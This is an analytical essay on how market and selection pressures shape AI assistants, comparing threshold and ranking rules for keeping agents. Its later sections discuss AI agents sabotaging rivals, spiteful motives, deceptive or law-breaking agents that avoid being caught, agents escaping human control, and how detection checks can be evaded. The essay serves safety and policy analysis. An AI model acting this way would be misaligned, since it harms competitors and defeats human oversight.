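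A growing market can still have a diversion ratio of 1. Suppose a new law requires 300 clinics to use an AI assistant, and only 100 used one before. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm each grow from 25 clinics to 75. If Ash closed down, all 75 of its clinics would have to switch to one of the other three.

Now suppose Ash changes its file format, which drives away 2 of its own clinics and 10 of Birch's. The 12 clinics choose again, and 3 go to each assistant. Ash finishes with 76 clinics instead of 75, and Birch finishes with 68. Ash has gained from the attack, even though Birch has still almost tripled in size. Ash gains whenever h > 3c, just as it would if the market weren't growing. Growth may even increase Ash's gain, because if new clinics tend to choose whatever their neighbours use, a clinic won early brings in others later.

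The result changes if the assistants create their own demand. Suppose there is no such law, and the market has tripled because each assistant has learned to do something the others can't. Ash can handle children's medicine, for example, and Birch can handle dentistry. Of each assistant's 75 clinics, 50 would go back to writing notes by hand rather than use another assistant. If Ash closed, its rivals would gain only 25 clinics. After the same attack, only 4 of the 12 clinics choose an assistant again, one for each vendor, and Ash ends up with 74 clinics.

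The outcome also changes if every assistant has run out of computing capacity and has a waiting list. If Ash closed, the others would have no room for its clinics. After the attack on Birch, clinics from the waiting lists fill all 12 places, so both vendors return to 75 and Ash neither gains nor loses from the attack.

| Why the market has grown | Clinics rivals gain if Ash closes | δ | Ash's clinics after the attack |
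|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic must have an assistant | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| Each assistant attracts its own clinics | 25 | 0.33 | 74 |
| All assistants are sold out | 0 | 0 | 75 |

A sold-out vendor can still profit from a rival's failure by raising its price. Suppose each clinic pays $100 a month. When Ash closes, its clinics join the waiting lists, which lets the three other vendors raise their price to $130. Ash loses $7,500 a month, and its rivals gain $6,750 without adding any clinics, so δ is 0 measured in clinics and 0.9 measured in revenue. Selection among prompts depends on the clinic figure if more clinics mean more copies, but a vendor deciding whether to attack a rival would care more about the revenue figure.

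Some evidence suggests that AI companies attract customers of their own. In early 2025 Fradkin found that developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a well-known coding test (60.4 per cent against 72.9). Many developers evidently didn't regard the two as interchangeable. But those who preferred Claude might still have used Gemini if Claude had disappeared, so we can't tell from this how many would have stopped using AI altogether.

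Fradkin also suggests that limited capacity may stop any one supplier from capturing the market. In July 2026 Anthropic let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on its most advanced public model, Claude Fable 5, originally because the company was short of compute. According to Willison, Anthropic nevertheless kept postponing Fable's removal from its subscription plans, partly because OpenAI had released a model of similar ability. Anthropic was rationing Fable and competing for customers at the same time, so its shortage can't have reduced δ to 0.

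### Revenue and customers in late 2026

Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October.

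| | Revenue, third quarter | Compared with a year earlier | Annualised, end of September | Annualised, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8bn | 12 times | $71bn | $81bn (end of October) |
| OpenAI | $10bn | Almost 3 times | About $50bn | About $50bn (end of November) |

The two companies report revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes it look larger than companies that report net revenue. The difference matters most for sales through partners, such as cloud companies. Axios reported in October that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI had circulated in September because someone had counted such sales in full. If the same adjustment applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion instead of $10 billion, still less than Anthropic's. Annualised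 revenue is also partly a forecast, since OpenAI calculates it from current subscriptions and projected customer usage over a year.

Google sells Gemini partly inside its cloud and office products, which makes a comparable revenue figure hard to extract.

The insiders whom Landymore cites blame OpenAI's lower-than-expected growth on a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, and on customers who didn't increase their spending. δ would be high if those customers spent the money on Claude instead, and 0 if they didn't spend it at all. OpenAI's revenue would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic took the growth that OpenAI had expected.

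Figures on individual businesses get a little closer. Each month, Ramp measures the share of US businesses in its sample that pay a given AI supplier any amount. The April figures come from Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026), and the later ones come from Ramp's letters, including *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* for June and *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July.

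| 2026 | Change in share paying Anthropic, percentage points | Change in share paying OpenAI, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| April | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| June | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| July | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| August | +0.3 | +0.1 |

In April the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 points, to 50.6 per cent. That month looks like soft selection, with a nearly fixed set of customers changing supplier. In the summer, Anthropic gained customers while OpenAI lost hardly any. Both companies' shares jumped by around seven points between the April and May figures, possibly because Ramp changed its sample or method, so the levels are harder to compare. The sample also has too many technology companies to represent US business as a whole.

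Businesses can pay both suppliers, so a gain for one needn't be a loss for the other. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent paid both in early 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Kharazian offers two explanations. Engineers and sales teams may prefer different models, in which case there is room for both suppliers. Or businesses may be trying a second supplier before choosing one, in which case the apparent room for both will disappear when the trials end.

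AI companies compete for new customers too. VentureBeat reports that by February Anthropic was winning about 70 per cent of its head-to-head contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. Each of these businesses enlarged the market, but when Anthropic won one that would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, OpenAI still lost a sale.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order unintentionally created a removal test like the one Conlon and Mortimer ran with snacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It began restoring them at the start of July.

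*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a commentator's website, concludes from OpenRouter data that the share Anthropic lost went mainly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The next table converts the article's weekly percentages into approximate token counts. For Z.ai, it uses the article's daily figures because the published share of zero for early June leaves out an older model, GLM-5.1.

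| Trillions of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| All companies | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic's usage fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens between the second week and the fourth, while Z.ai's rose by 1.9 trillion. Dividing Z.ai's gain by Anthropic's loss would give a δ of about 6 for Z.ai alone, which makes even less sense than the 2 that Conlon and Mortimer first got for Snickers. Most of Z.ai's growth must have had another cause.

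The obvious candidate is GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai announced on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, developers sent 50 billion tokens to GLM-5.1, fewer than the usual 63 billion. On Tuesday they sent 231 billion. If Fable's users had been moving to GLM because of the withdrawal, some of the increase should have come before the announcement. Fable's absence may still have helped GLM-5.2 attract attention, but the weekly figures can't show how much.

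Two other sources show little sign of diversion. In Ramp's data, Anthropic gained business customers in June and OpenAI didn't. The data wouldn't show whether a company kept its Claude subscription but moved its hardest work elsewhere. Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a reposted press article, says the restriction slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth then recovered. OpenAI's revenue also surged, but only in the following quarter, after it released GPT-5.6.

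Fable had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to those. When Fable came back, it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses in one of Ramp's samples bought from Anthropic. There was therefore probably little demand to divert.

OpenRouter could settle the question for its own customers, but they are unusual. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, models from Chinese laboratories account for more than half of its usage. Only 5.8 per cent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used any platform of this kind in June. The test would need daily records for each developer who had used Fable, showing how many of their requests went to older Claude models, went to rivals or stopped after 12 June. As with Ash and Birch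 under a single owner, requests that went to older Claude models would count as diverted to a rival only if selection acts on models rather than on companies. Similar developers who had never tried Fable would show how much usage GLM-5.2 gained for other reasons. If Anthropic had been able to switch Fable off for foreign users only, American users would have been an even better comparison group.

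### When growth slows

The argument from growth weakens as the market fills up. Suppose each of four assistant vendors needs 20 more clinics a month to cover its rising costs. If 100 new clinics a month start using an assistant, all four vendors can meet their targets without taking one another's customers. If only 5 do, a vendor can get its 20 only by taking at least 15 from the others. Masel's measure of crowding would also rise as the market filled up.

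Signs of such a slowdown had appeared by late 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 per cent in October, a pace of about 22 per cent a year. The fourfold annual growth that Menlo Ventures reports is equivalent to more than 12 per cent a month. In August, spending per employee among the top 1 per cent of businesses had fallen by 9.7 per cent, though Ramp warns that this figure is volatile and that many engineers take that month off. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth might slow sharply.

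It is too early to call this saturation. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* described a similar pause in November 2025, when the share of businesses in its sample paying for AI had levelled off at 45 per cent. By September 2026 the share had reached 55.9 per cent, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Better models may start another round of growth. Spending can also stall while usage keeps rising, because prices are falling. In that case, a model could keep gaining requests without taking any from a rival, even as suppliers competed for a fixed amount of money.

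Long-term commitments make a slowdown more dangerous for suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its annualised revenue in October. Anthropic therefore needs much more income than it earned in 2026. If the market stops growing before Anthropic reaches that level, it will have to get the rest from other companies' customers.

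### Competing for investors

By Alchian's standard, OpenAI shouldn't have survived 2026. Landymore reports that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, more than its revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, writes that Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted basis, but 24/7 Wall St. lists an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. A company can keep losing money for as long as investors cover the losses, so for now a place in investors' portfolios may matter more to OpenAI than a profit.

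Investors compare companies even when all of them are growing. In June Fortune (2026) reported talk that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen among investors buying from existing shareholders, and asked how investor demand for OpenAI and Anthropic would compare. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

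The amount of money available to AI companies isn't fixed, so selection here is less soft than it looks. A fund that invests only in AI has to choose among AI companies, but a pension fund that bought Anthropic's shares might otherwise have bought shares in a bank. If Anthropic had cancelled the sale and other AI companies had received $20 billion of the $81 billion, δ would have been about 0.25.

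One company's failure could even hurt its rivals. If OpenAI ran out of money, some investors might turn to Anthropic, but others might decide that all AI companies were bad investments and sell their shares in them. A company that damaged a rival's reputation with investors could therefore find it harder to raise money itself.

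## Choosing between thresholds and rankings

A developer that keeps only its best few agents, or an agency that buys only the best assistants, could often set a fixed standard instead. The choice affects how good the surviving systems are, how much pressure they face to improve, and whether they can gain by harming each other.

### Four rules for ten candidates

Suppose a health authority gives ten assistants the same 100 recorded consultations and counts how many accurate notes each one writes.

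| Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Fir | Hazel | Larch | Maple | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 85 | 82 | 79 | 74 | 71 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 45 |

A threshold rule could keep every assistant that scores at least 70, and a rank rule could keep the top three. The authority could also fill three places by lottery from those that score at least 70. Or it could keep every assistant that beats a frozen reference opponent, a retired assistant stored unchanged, which scores 77 on the same recordings.

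| Rule | Kept now | Elm's chance if it lowers Cedar's score by 4 | Kept if all ten gain 10 points | Kept if all ten lose 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70 | Top six | Stays at 100% | Top eight | None |
| Top three | Top three | Rises from 0 to 100% | Same three | Same three |
| Lottery among those with at least 70 | Three of the top six | Stays at 50% | Three of the top eight | None |
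| Beats the reference | Top four | Stays at 100% | Top six | None |

Under the rank rule, Elm can win a place by raising its own score by 4 points or by lowering Cedar's by 4. Lowering Cedar's score gains Elm nothing under the other three rules.

The lottery still leaves candidates some reason to harm rivals. If Elm could lower Hazel's score by 2 points, Hazel would miss the threshold, and the five remaining candidates would each have a 60 per cent chance instead of 50. But four others would benefit equally from Elm's effort. With 20 qualified candidates, excluding one would raise each remaining candidate's chance only from 15 to 15.8 per cent.

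This protection lowers quality, because winners of the lottery would average about 80 accurate notes, while the top three average 85. Ranking is also the only rule that gives Ash a reason to improve from 88 to 95, and it does so only if a rival is catching up. But if all ten assistants got worse by 20 points, the rank rule would still fill three places, with assistants that got about a third of their notes wrong.

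A reference opponent is most useful when quality has no natural scale. Clinicians may not be able to score how readable a note is, but they can say which of two notes they prefer. Each candidate is compared only with the reference, so one candidate's success doesn't take a place from another. A candidate could still learn to exploit the weaknesses of a single opponent, so the authority would do better to store several.

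### When harming others becomes a motive

A rule that rewards harm might also change a trained system's goals. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton recommend selecting models on absolute performance wherever the candidates interact. If a developer keeps only the highest scorer, a model can succeed by lowering the others' scores, which makes harming them a direct proxy for success.

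Suppose Ash has 10 points in a training game and Birch has 12, and Ash can give up 1 point to destroy 4 of Birch's. The attack leaves Ash with 9 and Birch with 8. A developer that keeps the higher scorer now keeps Ash instead of Birch. A developer that keeps every agent with at least 10 points would have kept both without the attack but now keeps neither.

Macé and colleagues fear that a model trained in the first way could come to value the harm for its own sake. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Their definition includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups.

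This definition concerns motives, whereas the evolutionary one concerns results. Ash's attack wins it a place, so Patel and colleagues would call the attack selfish harm whatever Ash wanted. A spiteful motive can even benefit the agent that has it, because opponents may give way if they expect the agent to fight whatever it might lose. But an agent that attacks only to win has no reason to continue once places are plentiful, while an agent that wants others to fail does. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect agents to protect their preferences from change, which makes preferences more likely to last than other habits.

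Macé and colleagues have several doubts about their proposal to reduce spite. Developers sometimes want an agent to punish bad behaviour, and nobody yet has a good test for telling justified punishment from spite. A well-meaning AI might get worse deals from others who knew it was less spiteful. The researchers expect this effect to be small, because opponents will often know little about the AI's preferences. They also don't know how reliably training shapes the goals a misaligned system ends up with. Overall, they judge that reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

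Absolute scoring can still reward harming rivals if the training game itself is a contest. Suppose Ash and Birch share 20 units of food and collect 10 each. If Ash drives Birch away, it collects 20, and its absolute score doubles. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues list both selection on relative performance and objectives that conflict from the start as causes of undesirable traits. Macé and colleagues accordingly recommend replacing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills, and giving agents some reward for benefiting others.

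Hammond and colleagues also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. Two assistants that bid for one contract are under competitive pressure even if later versions inherit nothing from the winner. They add that agents can acquire unwanted abilities, as well as unwanted dispositions, by adapting to each other. In one experiment they cite, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

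The link between relative selection and spite in language models is still mainly theoretical. Hammond and colleagues present Vallinder and Hughes's donation game as a case study, but every population in that game faced the same ranking rule, so the results don't show how the models would have behaved under a threshold.

### What ranking does better

One good argument for ranking, from Lazear and Rosen's 1981 theory of tournaments, is that it cancels out luck that affects all the contestants equally. If this year's recordings are unusually noisy, each of the ten assistants might write 10 fewer accurate notes. Elm, Fir and Hazel would then fall below the threshold of 70 and lose their places, although they are as good as before. A ranking would still select the same top three.

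The benefit depends on how much of the luck the candidates share. Suppose a score is the candidate's true quality, plus shared luck with standard deviation u, plus the candidate's own luck with standard deviation v. The typical error in a single score is then

√(u² + v²)

When the authority compares two candidates, the shared luck disappears but each brings its own, so the typical error in the difference is

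√(2v²)

Comparing two systems is more reliable than scoring one alone when the error they share (u) is greater than the error specific to each (v), because the shared error cancels in a comparison. If u is 10 points and v is 4, the error is about 10.8 points for a score and 5.7 for a comparison. If u is only 2 and v is still 4, the score is more reliable, with an error of about 4.5 points.

However, a ranking can't distinguish noisy recordings from a decline in all ten assistants, because both leave the order unchanged. The reference opponent's score can help tell them apart. If the recordings are noisy, its score should also fall 10 points, from 77 to 67, and the same four candidates will beat it. If the candidates have become worse, the reference will still score 77. Comparing each candidate with the reference removes the effect of shared luck without making the candidates compete with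 each other, provided that noise affects the old assistant about as much as the new ones.

Ranking also works when nobody knows what standard to set. An authority buying its first assistants might demand 95 accurate notes and reject all ten candidates, or demand 40 and accept all ten. Even a sensible threshold stops separating candidates as AI improves. Once the weakest candidate writes 70 accurate notes, every candidate passes a threshold of 70.

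The authority can raise the threshold, but it should base the new figure on a standard from outside the contest, such as the accuracy of notes that clinicians write themselves. If it used the current candidates' average, which is 70.3, destroying 10 of a rival's points would lower the threshold by 1 point for everyone else. Candidates just below the threshold would then benefit from harming rivals.

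### Keeping the ranking but reducing the harm

An authority that needs a ranking can still make attacks on rivals less rewarding, most directly by testing each candidate separately. If Elm never has access to Cedar's software, files or test environment, it can reach third place only by improving or by cheating on the test. Jaderberg and colleagues' training method ranked models without rewarding sabotage because the models had no such access to one another.

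Testing each assistant separately doesn't show how it behaves around others, which may matter once clinics use it. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents against a diverse population of other agents, including malicious ones. The authority could use agents that aren't candidates, so that an assistant wouldn't gain a place by harming them. It would still have to count the harm against the assistant, or the test could still reward aggression.

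Adding places can shift the incentive to harm a rival from one candidate to another. With six places instead of three, Elm is safe and has no reason to attack Cedar, but Larch, now first below the cutoff, has a reason to attack Hazel. The incentive disappears only if there are more places than acceptable candidates. If the authority opened ten places and still required a score of 70, only the top six would get in, and none of them would gain from another's failure.

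Harming a rival becomes less worthwhile as the number of competitors grows if everyone shares the freed places, as in the inequality h > (N − 1)c. This doesn't happen under strict ranking, because Elm has to overtake only one rival however many others there are, and in a larger field the next rival is likely to be closer.

Penalties for interference have to be larger than they might seem, because some attacks go undetected. Suppose a place is worth $1 million to Elm's vendor, an attack on Cedar is certain to win it, and the authority catches one attack in five. If the only penalty is disqualification, the attack is worth $800,000 on average, because Elm ranked fourth and had no place to lose. To make the attack unprofitable on average, the authority would have to add a fine of more than $4 million.

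A fine has no effect on selection among agents if their developer just copies the winners. Elm's prompt would leave no copies if Elm behaved well and an average of 0.8 copies if Elm attacked. To stop the prompt from spreading, the developer would have to remove more than four other agents of the same lineage each time it caught one attacking. Even then, the penalties would favour attacks that are hard to detect.

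### Who controls the rule

All these remedies assume that someone can set and enforce the rule. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that human control will be enough, because the people who choose AI systems are themselves competing. Companies and armed forces that use the most effective agents will outcompete those that don't, and the agents that spread may be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained.

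Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, and though it may seldom use them, it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers can build agents that displace its own. Hendrycks presents the scenario as hypothetical, and proposes better objectives, internal constraints on agents, and institutions such as regulation to prevent it.

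On this view, choosers could reward harmlessness in a single contest and still fail overall. Suppose Ash's vendor copies only agents that obey the law, and Birch's vendor copies whichever agents earn most. If both bid for one contract and the buyer looks only at price, Birch may win, and Ash's selection for lawful agents will have made no difference. But if most of Ash's clinics would go back to handwriting rather than use Birch, Ash can survive without matching Birch's methods. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where δ is high between the companies as well as between their agents.

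In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that selection doesn't have to produce selfishness. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces to argue that a process can meet these conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow ideas across lineages, redesign whole systems at once and can partly foresee the results.

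Boudry and Friederich prefer the comparison with domestication, in which people control reproduction and choose traits such as obedience. People can still choose the traits when the number of places is fixed. If ten dogs compete for three prizes and the judges reward calmness, breeders will produce calmer dogs. But people have also bred dogs for fighting, so the comparison shows only that people can reward harmlessness.

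The two philosophers also consider whether a competitive market could produce selfish AIs by accident, and look for lessons in nuclear energy and aviation. Aviation shows how the rules in the health authority's example might fit together. Regulators require aircraft to meet fixed safety standards, and airlines then compete for passengers, so an airline can't win customers by offering cheaper flights on an aircraft that failed certification.

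### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, the biology and AI researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took a more pessimistic view of domestication. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in open environments.

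The researchers doubt that breeders can stay in control. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI systems escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for ways around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that control has to be centralised and complete.

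Boudry answers their main objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and later published a shorter version as a letter in PNAS. Boudry argues that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to escape, because chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is a fair reply to the claim that the two always go together. It is less reassuring about agents that can write code and use the internet, since a chess program has no means of interfering with the people who choose it.

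Müller and his co-authors also object that AI has many selectors. A developer may prefer obedient models, but platforms may then favour engaging ones, and criminals may favour ones good at attacking. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders produced today's dogs and crops, and that varied preferences make it less likely that a single selfish type will take over everywhere.

Variety in buyers' preferences can protect the harmless types if each buyer fills its own places. If one hospital prefers cautious assistants and another prefers fast ones, both types can survive. But if both hospitals have to buy through a single tender that rewards speed, the cautious type loses its place even though one hospital still prefers it.

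*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders judge complex systems by what they do and can't rule out rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an assistant makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 consultations, a test with 1,000 consultations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A ranking based on that test would then give no credit to a rival that never made the error.

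In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand the systems they select, but points out that animal breeders selected for visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Breeders, however, could usually correct their mistakes over many generations. Developers can copy a faulty model much more widely before anyone notices. Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same few models may share the same failures.

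Boudry also argues that a language model doesn't benefit from deceiving, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. Sometimes it does. El and Zou trained models on whichever message won over a simulated audience, so a misleading message that won affected the next version. Boudry's point that laboratories retrain models when they find deception is stronger, since retraining selects against the deception they find.

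### How good the checks have to be

How much detection is enough can be worked out for a simple contest. Suppose that, without checks, a harmful agent leaves 1 + a copies for every copy that a harmless one leaves. Checks remove a share q of the harmful agents and wrongly remove a share f of the harmless ones. Harmless agents then gain ground when

1 − f > (1 + a)(1 − q)

| Advantage of harmful agents, a | Share of harmful agents that checks must catch, if f is 10% |
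|---|---|
| 25% | More than 28% |
| 100% | More than 55% |
| 400% | More than 82% |

People choosing among AI agents can therefore favour harmless ones even when the number of places is fixed, and their checks don't have to be perfect. But the calculation assumes that all harmful agents are equally easy to catch. If some harmful agents have the 25 per cent advantage and checks catch only 5 per cent of that group, they will spread even while the more obvious ones disappear. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how human responses affect the reproduction of AI lineages, and also finds that selection favours alignment only if people target their responses accurately enough.

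Ranking agents by harmlessness would give them a new reason to sabotage each other. If the authority kept the three assistants with the fewest recorded violations, Elm could gain by provoking Cedar into a violation or by falsely reporting one. Elm would gain nothing from a false report if the authority instead kept every assistant that stayed within a fixed limit on violations. The authority could also apply that limit first and then rank the remaining assistants by quality, which it would test separately. A false report could then still remove a competitor before the ranking, so the authority would have to check the reports itself.

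For a rule of this kind, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests that regulators assess whether a system can create new instances and pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code, and whether selection can act on the results. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each lineage and could release an agent only under conditions such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment. These records would also let a developer penalize a whole lineage, but they wouldn't show which agents had caused unnoticed harm.

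Human choosers lose much of this control if AI systems design and spread their own successors. Harris models that situation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) and suggests that basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement could reduce the risk. Flattering or deceiving a judge is less likely to raise an objective score, but agents can also exploit flaws in a test. Both sides of the dispute support some of the proposed safeguards. For example, Boudry backs the call by Müller and his co-authors for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, since nobody could choose a threshold or a ranking after such a release.
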